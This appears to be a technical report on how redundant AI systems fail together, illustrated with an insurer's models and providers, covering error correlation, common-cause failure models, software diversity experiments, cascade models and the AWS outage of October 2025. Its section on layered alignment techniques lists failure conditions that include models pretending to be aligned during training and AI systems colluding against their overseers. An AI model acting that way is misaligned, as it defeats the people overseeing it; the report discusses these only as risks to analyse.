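Each model is wrong on 20% of all claims, so an analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 4%, or 40 claims. Both are actually wrong on 80, which gives a correlation of (0.08 − 0.04)/(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.25. This correlation comes entirely from some claims being harder than others. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, failures of separately written programs are correlated for the same reason.

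Jo and colleagues reanalysed two leaderboards with a baseline that estimates how difficult each question is. Most of the apparent correlations between models shrank, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations nearly vanished, because a question that all of those models got wrong looked hard. The correlations returned when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

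Jo and colleagues found that models on the Hugging Face leaderboard formed two clusters, which followed who had made the models and which family they belonged to rather than what they were good at. They take this as evidence of some real monoculture, but consider the question unresolved for HELM, the other leaderboard. They advise analysts to decide in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, and then to check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

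Kohli partly avoids the problem by measuring difficulty from people's answers. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the more they disagreed, the harder Kohli rated it. This difficulty alone would have produced an average correlation of about 0.06 between the nine models, but the observed average was 0.39. This is good evidence that the models share something beyond questions that people find hard. Some of the correlation could still come from questions that are easy for people but hard for any language model, although a buyer might reasonably count those as a shared weakness.

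The objection doesn't change how often the insurer's main and backup models will both be wrong, which is about 80 claims in 1,000 if next year's claims resemble the test claims.

The objection does matter when the insurer chooses a remedy. If any model would get the hard claims wrong, replacing B with a less similar model of the same accuracy won't reduce the 80, and the insurer should send those claims to a person. If the models fail together because of common ancestry, a less similar model could help.

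The share of hard claims also matters when the insurer applies a published correlation to its own work. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 claims are hard and the models stay the same. Both models are then wrong on the same 16 claims instead of 80, yet the correlation between their errors rises from 0.25 to 0.375. The insurer should therefore count joint failures on its own claims, separately for easy and hard ones.

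### Training accurate models that fail separately

*Algorithmic monoculture* is a worry even when the shared algorithm is good. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem and showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would (as described in Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026).

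Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This shows how little an applicant may gain by trying another firm, though it doesn't measure mistakes, because some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable.

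Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their answer depends on why a model fails. Suppose the insurer trains two small models on its past claims so that one can check the other. If the data contain no houseboat claims, both models may mishandle houseboats, and retraining them on the same data won't help. If one claim in 1,000 involves a houseboat, a sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 claims, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for extra data.

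Other failures come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting weights. Training again on the same data with new random choices can produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove this for *pointwise replicable* methods, whose prediction on any given case rarely changes when the random choices stay fixed and only the training sample changes. Suppose the prediction changes with probability r, and a single model gets the case wrong with probability q, where q is below one half. Then for at least a share 1 − √r of possible datasets, the chance that all k models trained on the dataset get the case wrong is at most (2q + √r)^k. With q = 5%, r = 1% and three models, this bound is (0.1 + 0.1)³, or 0.8%, for at least 90% of datasets.

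Replicable methods need a lot of data, so unless the developer needs replicability for another reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of training each model on a separate portion of the data. The models' failures are then independent, and if each fails with probability q, the chance that all k fail is q^k. For three models with q = 5%, that is about 1 in 8,000. However, each portion has to be large enough to train an accurate model. Even with a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails.

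These are mathematical results about yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave further work on models that share a pretrained base for the future. Sharing a base is the usual situation for a company that adapts a language model. If the insurer adapted two copies of one base model on separate halves of its claims, both could still inherit mistakes from the base. The insurer would do better to start from two different bases and get some houseboat claims from another insurer.

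## Estimating how often systems fail together

The insurer's map shows what its systems have in common, and a test on past claims shows how often A's and B's models get the same claim wrong. To judge whether B is a good enough fallback for the customer agent, the insurer also needs to estimate how many hours a year both providers will be down at once. Nuclear engineers make this kind of estimate for backup pumps and generators, and much of their method applies here.

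### The beta-factor model

Suppose each provider is down for a share Q of the year. In the beta-factor model, a share β of that downtime comes from causes that take down both providers, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. Both are down when a common cause strikes, which has probability βQ, or when two separate outages happen to overlap, which has probability ((1 − β)Q)². Adding these gives a close approximation:

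joint unavailability ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q = 0.005, each provider is down for about 44 hours a year. If the outages are independent (β = 0), the customer agent has no working model for 0.005² × 8,760 = 0.2 hours a year, or about 13 minutes. If β = 0.1, it has no working model for (0.0005 + 0.0045²) × 8,760, or about 4.6 hours a year. Common causes account for all but 11 minutes of that.

Dependence reduces the benefit of making each part more reliable, as with the engineer who approves two changes. If both providers halved their downtime and β stayed at 0.1, joint downtime would fall only by half, to 2.2 hours. Even a β of 0.005 would double the original 13 minutes of joint downtime.

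Analysts usually define β as the share of a component's failures that also affect its backup. This equals the shared fraction of downtime only if shared outages last about as long as separate ones. If A has nineteen one-hour outages of its own and one ten-hour outage that it shares with B, the shared outage is 5% of A's outages but about a third of its downtime. The insurer cares about downtime, so it should calculate β from hours.

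### Alpha factors for three or more systems

In the beta-factor model, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, a common cause takes down every component in the group. That is too pessimistic for larger groups, because a fault may strike two providers and spare a third. The alpha-factor model counts these cases separately. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define α_k as the share of failure events that take down exactly k of the m components in a group:

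α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here n_k is the number of events in which exactly k components failed. Suppose the insurer adds a third provider, C, and records 50 events. One provider fails in 45 of them, two fail in 4, and all three fail in 1. The alpha factors are then 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

Counted provider by provider, these events make 45 + 8 + 3 = 56 outages, of which 11 were shared. A beta-factor model would set β at 11/56, or about 20%, and predict that all three providers are down together for 8.6 hours a year. But only 3 of the 56 outages belong to the event that struck all three, which gives 2.3 hours. (Both figures assume Q = 0.005 and outages of equal length, and ignore overlaps between separate events.)

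### Where published values come from

The best-known values come from American nuclear plants. According to the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the plants' event and equipment reports for failures with a common cause and enter them in a database. The current values use data from 2006 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues report that the laboratory updates them every five years.

For one type of pump failure, α₂ is 0.0107, so about 1% of failure events in a group of two pumps affect both. About 2% of a single pump's failures are shared, because each shared event counts as a failure of both pumps. The figure also varies by cause, at 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental causes such as fire or extreme temperature.

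Engineers who lack such data can use the method in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The method scores a design on features such as physical separation and diversity, then converts the score into a β.

None of these values describes two AI providers. The NRC groups components that are usually alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and A and B may share few of these traits. Ma and colleagues raise a similar concern about applying the database to pumps in separate reactor units, where the links are probably weaker than within a unit. But AI providers can also have couplings that pumps lack, such as software updates delivered over the internet, or a loss of capacity when a rival's customers switch to them. The insurer can use the method, but the β of 0.1 used above is only an illustration.

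It should also keep known shared parts out of β. Ma and colleagues recommend this for digital control systems in nuclear plants. When one such system affects several components, they say the analyst should model the dependence explicitly. The insurer's gateway is a similar case. If it is down 0.05% of the time, it adds 4.4 hours a year to the customer agent's downtime, whatever β is. That nearly doubles the 4.6 hours, and no choice of provider would reduce the gateway's downtime.

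### Why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

Systems can make correlated errors simply because some inputs are hard for any system, as with the insurer's hard claims. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much this raises the rate of joint failure, even when the teams that build the systems never communicate.

They imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives

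P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is the independent estimate. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is never negative, so separately built programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose each of two programs fails half the time on 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each program's average failure rate is 5%, so assuming independence gives an estimate that both fail on 0.05² = 0.25% of inputs. But both actually fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of inputs, ten times as many. When one program fails, the input must be in that 10%, so the other fails with probability 50% instead of 5%.

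The same average rate can produce very different results, depending on how concentrated the failures are.

| Inputs that can cause failure | Chance of failure on each | Average failure rate | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Half | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| One in ten | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| One in twenty | 100% | 5% | 5% |

A vote doesn't necessarily help. In the third row, a majority of three programs fails on half of the hard inputs, which is 5% of all inputs and no better than a single program. If the chance of failure on hard inputs were 60%, the vote would do worse than one program, because the wrong answers would usually win. (This counts any two failures as a failed vote, even if the wrong answers differ.)

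According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), engineers have rarely been able to use the formula for prediction because estimating θ(x) requires many separately written programs, and few projects could pay for more than two or three. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have since made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions of one specification. Versions from a single language model, though, would only show which inputs tend to cause failures in that model's programs, and a different model's programs might fail on other inputs.

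### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The idea of writing several versions of a program and taking a vote, or *N-version programming*, dates from the 1970s. Its advocates expected versions by separate teams to fail more or less independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put this to the test. (Leveson later co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.)

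Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

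Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more failed. There were 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

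About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers.

Using several versions still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about 1. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

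The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the study had measured a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming. They objected to the small program, the lack of required development standards and the 200-case acceptance test. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

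In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA team counted identical faults but never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also argue that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated so many of the algorithms that it left programmers little room to differ. They add that a NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

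The reply's argument about independence is convincing, and the NASA result is the best evidence for it. Neither side had measured how far a stricter process would reduce joint failures. All of these experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the problem they studied.

### Choosing methods that differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

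P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails, in which case they fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose two programs each fail half the time on one tenth of inputs.

| Overlap between the hard inputs | Both programs fail |
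|---|---|
| The same tenth is hard for both | 2.5% |
| The tenths are unrelated, so 1% of inputs are hard for both | 0.25% |
| The tenths don't overlap | 0% |

The last row may be hard to achieve. Littlewood and colleagues know of no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The Knight and Leveson data gave a positive covariance, and the only negative example Littlewood and colleagues cite came from a somewhat contrived experiment with planted errors. Other things being equal, two programs built with different methods should still fail together less often than two built with the same method, which makes the system more reliable when it needs only one of them to work. This result doesn't extend to majority voting, where using different methods can make the system less reliable.

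For the insurer, this means a second model should be good at the claims A gets wrong. If A often misreads handwritten forms, a model that reads handwriting well but makes more mistakes on foreign-language claims could be a better check than one with a slightly higher overall score. But a very inaccurate second model would fail often enough to cancel the benefit of making different mistakes.

### Layers of AI safety measures

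AI developers also rely on redundancy through *defence in depth*, which means using several safety measures so that if one fails, another still works. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example of ten measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

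The beta-factor model covers the cases between these extremes. If each of the ten measures fails 10% of the time, and 10% of those failures have a cause that defeats all ten, they fail together 1% of the time. If only 1% of the failures have such a cause, the joint rate is 0.1%, which is still ten million times the rate for independent failures.

Dung and Mai then ask which techniques for *alignment* (making AI systems behave as intended) might fail under the same conditions. They consider seven conditions:

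- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Spillover: narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely.
- Evaluation: judging work is not much easier than doing it.
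- Generalisation: what a model learns in alignment training carries over dangerously to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training favours answers that people rate highly | Capability, deception, spillover, evaluation, generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
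| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spillover, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
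| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

The three techniques at the top are easy to add to current training methods, but they share almost all their failure conditions, so a developer that uses all three has far less protection than three independent techniques would give. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Under any other condition that threatens one of them, the developer can rely only on the other, so the pair covers more cases but has no backup in those cases. They also know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

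A less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails under different conditions. Suppose, as in the Eckhardt–Lee example, that a developer has a measure that fails half the time in a difficult tenth of situations and never otherwise, so it fails 5% of the time overall. Adding a second measure with the same weakness leaves a 2.5% chance that both fail. Adding an independent measure that fails 20% of the time leaves a 1% chance, even though that measure is four times as likely to fail on its own.

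Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It lists plausible shared weaknesses but gives no probabilities, and two techniques that share five unlikely failure conditions could fail together less often than two that share one likely condition. Some entries are also debatable. For instance, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the accompanying text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety testing, which many developers would count among their layers. Those might fail under different conditions, although the shared test environment at Irregular shows that they too can fail together from a common cause.

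### Deciding without a measured β

No one appears to have published a measured β for AI services. As a forecast, the 4.6-hour figure is therefore a guess, but the formula can still show which decisions depend on β.

Without any information about β, the insurer knows that the two providers can't be down together for more than 44 hours a year, which is each provider's total downtime. If the links between them never make joint outages less likely, the minimum is 0.2 hours, the figure for independent failures. The results between those limits are as follows.

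| β | Hours a year with both providers down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 1 | 44 |

Suppose a manual procedure for urgent questions costs €20,000 a year to maintain, and without it, each hour when both providers are down costs €10,000. The procedure pays for itself if joint outages exceed two hours a year, which happens when β is above about 4%. The insurer then only has to judge whether β is above or below 4%. If A and B share a building, a β below 4% would be hard to defend. If the break-even point were 60%, the insurer could probably do without the procedure.

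Outage records can narrow the range, but slowly. If B stayed up throughout A's last 20 outages, the insurer could be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of A's outages are shared. Getting that figure below 4% would take 74 outages without an overlap.

The rate of wrong answers is easier to bound, because an insurer handles many claims. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 cases without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than one in a thousand. The insurer could test for joint failures this way by having both models sort 4,600 past claims. Stronger guarantees soon become impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

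### Why attacks need separate estimates

All these models average over situations that nobody chose. Littlewood and colleagues stress that software's failure rate depends on its environment, and that tests in one environment can't predict the rate in another. An attacker deliberately changes the environment, so tests run without one can't predict the failure rate under attack.

In the example where a tenth of inputs are hard, ordinary users defeat both programs 2.5% of the time. A fraudster who had learned which claims are hard would send only those, raising the rate to 25% even though neither program had become worse. If outcomes were independent across claims, sending ten different hard claims would give the fraudster a 94% chance of getting at least one past both programs.

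A β estimated from past outages has the same limitation. If an attacker controls the gateway and can cut off A and B together, β is effectively 1.

The insurer should therefore exclude attacks from the 4.6-hour figure and estimate them as separate scenarios. For each one, it can ask which systems would fail if the attack succeeded and how long recovery would take. The answers are useful even if nobody can estimate how likely the attack is.

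### Records that would supply estimates

The insurer's gateway log is already the start of a database. Claims triage calls A all day and the fraud checker calls B, so the log shows when each provider stopped responding. Other sources would add more data.

| Record | What it could estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's log of failed requests | β for A and B, in hours | A gateway fault looks like a joint outage |
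| Providers' public status pages | Alpha factors for several providers | Providers choose what to report and may omit the cause |
| Reports of major technology incidents to financial supervisors under DORA | Common causes across many firms | Smaller outages are missing |
| Past claims sorted by both models | Joint wrong answers, for easy and hard claims | Someone has to know the right answers |
| Results from every safety layer on the same test inputs | Whether the layers fail together | Tests may not resemble real use |

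An outage record needs start and end times, the services affected, and the cause, if known. The nuclear database sorts causes into five groups (component, design, environment, human and other), which would be a reasonable start for AI services.

The records have to include outages that affect only one provider, because the fraction of outages that are shared depends on the total number of outages. Suppose there are 200 single-provider outages and 5 shared ones, and the press reports all the shared ones but only 20 of the others. An analyst working from news stories would conclude that 20% of outages are shared, when the true figure is 2.4%.

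If a system stops checking a request as soon as one safety layer blocks it, the later layers never process it, and the records don't show whether they would have caught it too. A developer can fill this gap by running every layer on a sample of test inputs and recording each result.

Even good records may contain few shared failures. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at American nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they expect this decline to make the parameters harder to estimate. A single insurer would see far fewer events, so it would need to pool its records with those of other customers of the same providers.

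## Modelling how a failure spreads

The beta-factor and Eckhardt–Lee models apply to systems that fail together because of something they share. A cascade needs a different kind of model, because each failure makes the next one more likely. Four families of cascade model are in common use, each with its own rule for how failure passes between nodes.

| Model | Inputs | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
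| Threshold | A map of the links, and a threshold for each node | A node fails once a large enough share of its neighbours has failed | Whether one failure can spread through much of the network |
| Overload | The map, plus each node's normal load and spare capacity | A failed node's load moves elsewhere, and any node pushed over its capacity fails too | The share of the network that stays connected |
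| Mutually dependent networks | Two maps, and a list of which node in one needs which node in the other | A node fails if its partner fails or if it loses touch with the main part of its own network | The amount of damage at which both networks collapse |
| Inoperability input–output | The share of each system's loss that passes to each other system, and an initial loss | Direct and indirect losses add up | The share of its normal work that each system loses |

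### Threshold spread

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asked how a small shock can spread through a large network that has survived many similar shocks. In his model, a node fails when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have failed. If φ = 0.18, one failed neighbour is enough to make a node with five neighbours fail (1/5 = 0.2), but not a node with six (1/6 ≈ 0.17). Watts calls a node *vulnerable* if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail, which happens when it has at most 1/φ neighbours.

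A single failure can spread widely only if vulnerable nodes link up across the network. Let p_k be the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρ_k the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z the average number of neighbours. Large cascades are possible when

Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z

A random link leads to a node with k neighbours with probability k p_k / z. If that node is vulnerable, it can pass the failure along its other k − 1 links. Dividing both sides by z therefore shows that the condition is met when each link carrying a failure leads, on average, to more than one further link that carries it.

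In random networks with φ = 0.18, large cascades can occur when the average node has between about one and six neighbours. With fewer links, the network is in too many separate pieces for a failure to spread far, and with more, most nodes have enough healthy neighbours to withstand one failure. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a simpler estimate of the upper limit, 1/φ, which is 5.6 here. In simple disease models, by contrast, every contact is another chance of infection, so adding links always helps the disease to spread.

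Past experience is most misleading at the upper limit. Watts simulated 1,000 shocks to networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours. One shock brought down the whole network, and the rest died out quickly. Someone who had seen only the small failures would have thought the network very stable.

Watts's condition applies when the first failures are a tiny fraction of the network, roughly one node in a thousand. For AI systems, this is the assumption most likely to fail. If 30% of the agents in a network use the same model, a faulty update to that model can make 30% of the nodes fail at once. About 30% of the average node's neighbours have then failed, which is well above the 18% threshold, so having many neighbours no longer protects it.

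### Overload

In 2002 Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, modelled networks that carry something, such as electricity or internet traffic. A node's load L is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α is the spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails, traffic moves again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

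In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, where a few nodes had very many links, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disconnected more than 3,000 others, even though every node had 20% spare capacity. Removing a random node usually did little. When every node had three links, no cascades occurred even with only 5% spare capacity. Spare capacity also affects how much time people have to respond. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reports that overloads spread at a nearly constant speed, which is higher when nodes have less spare capacity.

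The same reasoning applies roughly to a market of AI providers. Suppose each provider can handle 20% more than its usual traffic (α = 0.2), and when one fails, all its users switch to the others in proportion to their size. If the failed provider had 10% of the market, the others get 11% more traffic (10/90) and can handle it. If it had 25%, they get 33% more (25/75) and all overload. The threshold is a market share of α/(1 + α), or about 17% here. Real users would not all switch, so the true threshold is probably higher. Users switching between providers is one explanation to test for the chatbot outages of September 2026.

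Motter and Lai assume that load moves around but doesn't grow. This assumption is the most likely to fail for AI services, because a program that gets no response usually resends its request.

### Outages that outlast their trigger

A *metastable failure* is an outage that keeps itself going after its original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests time out, so programs resend them, and the load rises to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so the service stays overloaded.

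In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. The program sending the requests waits nine seconds for an answer and retries up to three times. The load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to normal. Ten minutes later the queue was still full. The server spent most of its time on requests whose senders had already stopped waiting and retried. Cutting the incoming load to 8 requests a second let the server recover quickly.

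A server can fail to recover from a surge in requests even if its normal load is only half its capacity. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) modelled a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Senders waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. The load then rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server had not recovered half an hour after the surge. With room for 35, it recovered, probably because a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so every queued request is answered before its sender gives up. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as senders wait. The long queue also caused a lasting failure when they ran a dummy service on Amazon's own infrastructure.

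The insurer's gateway could multiply requests in the same way. If the customer agent tries each request up to four times, and the gateway makes up to four attempts each time, one question from a policyholder can become sixteen requests to provider A.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace metastable failures to parts that each behave sensibly alone but destabilise one another. Retrying helps the sender and queueing helps the server, yet together they can sustain an outage. In their model, the server avoids this if it answers original requests before retries. They add that the symptom can be oscillation instead of overload, as at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

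There is good evidence that such failures happen in practice. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable. Some reports had too little detail to classify the failure firmly. The cases involve ordinary cloud software, but Isaacs and colleagues cite an outage at OpenAI as a recent example of a metastable failure.

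### Networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks in which every node needs a partner in the other. Their example is power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need power. When some nodes fail, their partners fail. These failures cut other nodes off from the main part of their network, so those nodes and their partners fail too. The process continues until the surviving nodes are connected in both networks, or none are left.

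Let ⟨k⟩ be the average number of links per node within each network, and p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage. A single random network keeps a large working core if p is above 1/⟨k⟩, while two mutually dependent random networks keep one only if p is above about 2.46/⟨k⟩.

| With four links per node | Single network | Two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial loss that destroys the core | 75% | 39% |
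| Share of nodes working just before that point | Almost none | 31% |
| How the core disappears | Gradually | All at once |

The suddenness of the collapse is a bigger problem than the lower limit. An operator watching a single network lose nodes would see its core shrink towards nothing. With two dependent networks, almost a third of all nodes are still working just before one more small loss brings everything down.

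Highly connected nodes help a single network survive random failures, because most random failures miss them. They have the opposite effect in dependent networks, where a highly connected node may rely on a partner with only one or two links and fails when that partner gets cut off.

The assumption least likely to hold for AI is that dependence runs both ways, since mutual links are rare, as the opening section noted. A chatbot can also work without being connected to the largest group of other chatbots. The model suits particular loops better than whole markets. For example, a cloud company might use an AI agent to repair the data centres that the agent runs in.

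### The insurer's losses in a linear model

The inoperability input–output model adapts Wassily Leontief's economic tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang applied the idea to infrastructure in 2001. Each system has an *inoperability* q, the share of its normal work that it can't do. The matrix A contains the share of each system's loss that passes directly to each other system, and c lists the losses that come from outside. The total losses satisfy q = Aq + c, which gives

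q = (I − A)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the insurer's fraud checker loses 20% of its capacity. Triage has to hold some claims until their fraud results arrive, so it loses 0.4 of whatever the fraud checker loses. The customer agent can't answer questions about claims on hold, so it loses 0.5 of what triage loses. The agent also collects missing documents for the fraud checker, which therefore loses a further 0.3 of what the agent loses. These figures are invented, and they lead to three equations:

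- fraud checker = 20% + 0.3 × customer agent
- triage = 0.4 × fraud checker
- customer agent = 0.5 × triage

| | Fraud checker | Triage | Customer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time round the loop | 20.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Second time adds | 1.2% | 0.48% | 0.24% |
| Third time adds | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Final loss | 21.3% | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Each trip round the loop adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06 times as much loss as the one before, so the additions soon become negligible. The fraud checker's final loss is 20% / (1 − 0.06), or about 21.3%.

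A fault in the shared gateway would be much worse. If it directly caused a 20% loss in each system, the final losses would be 30.9% for the fraud checker, 32.3% for triage and 36.2% for the customer agent. The agent loses the least of the three when the fault starts in the fraud checker but the most when it starts in the gateway, so which system is most exposed depends on where the fault starts. Related methods, such as DebtRank from finance, rank nodes by the damage their failure would cause.

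This model's losses are always proportional to the initial shock, so increasing the shock never causes a sudden collapse, whereas the other three models all have a tipping point. Doubling the fraud checker's initial loss to 40% doubles the final losses to 42.6%, 17.0% and 8.5%. Stronger links would also increase the losses. If the loop returned 0.9 of each loss instead of 0.06, the fraud checker's final loss would be ten times its initial one. But the analyst sets the link strengths beforehand, and they don't change with the size of the shock.

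Fixed links are also the assumption most likely to fail for AI systems. Staff might clear the backlog from a 10% loss by hand, without any effect on triage, while a 50% loss could fill a queue and stop triage completely. The formula also gives impossible answers for large shocks, such as turning an initial loss of 95% in the fraud checker into 101%. Inoperability measures only lost work, so it is zero for a fraud checker that processes every claim but gets half of them wrong. The model is best for small, temporary losses of capacity.

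### Claims that rest on simulation

The claim that a small fault in one AI system can bring down most of a large network of them rests on mathematics and simulation alone, and nobody appears to have observed it happening. The idea that AI markets have a critical point beyond which they suddenly collapse also rests only on mathematics and simulation. Motter and Lai used real maps of the Internet and the western American power grid but simulated the loads and the failures. The market-share calculation above is arithmetic and uses no data on how chatbot users behave in an outage.

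Even less evidence supports the cascades that Xing and Lin (2025) describe in *Looking Forward*. These run up through the layers of an AI system, from hardware to models to agents, or back down when an agent's poor choices strain the layers below. Xing and Lin offer no measurements and treat mapping these paths as an open research problem.

Short cascades between organisations are better documented. The attackers who compromised the Trivy scanner went on to attack LiteLLM and then its users. Cascades inside a large cloud provider are better documented still, and one stopped thousands of companies' systems in October 2025.

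### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events.

The first fault was in the system that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program writes lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. That night one copy ran very slowly while another applied a newer plan and started to delete old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because it had checked only at the start that its plan was the newest. The other copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB with no address.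 None of the three copies could restore the address, so engineers had to do it by hand.

AWS had installed three copies for reliability. They ran separately but wrote to the same record, and the fault occurred when two of them interfered with each other.

| Pacific time | What went wrong | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 23:48–02:25 | Programs couldn't connect to DynamoDB | Its address record was empty |
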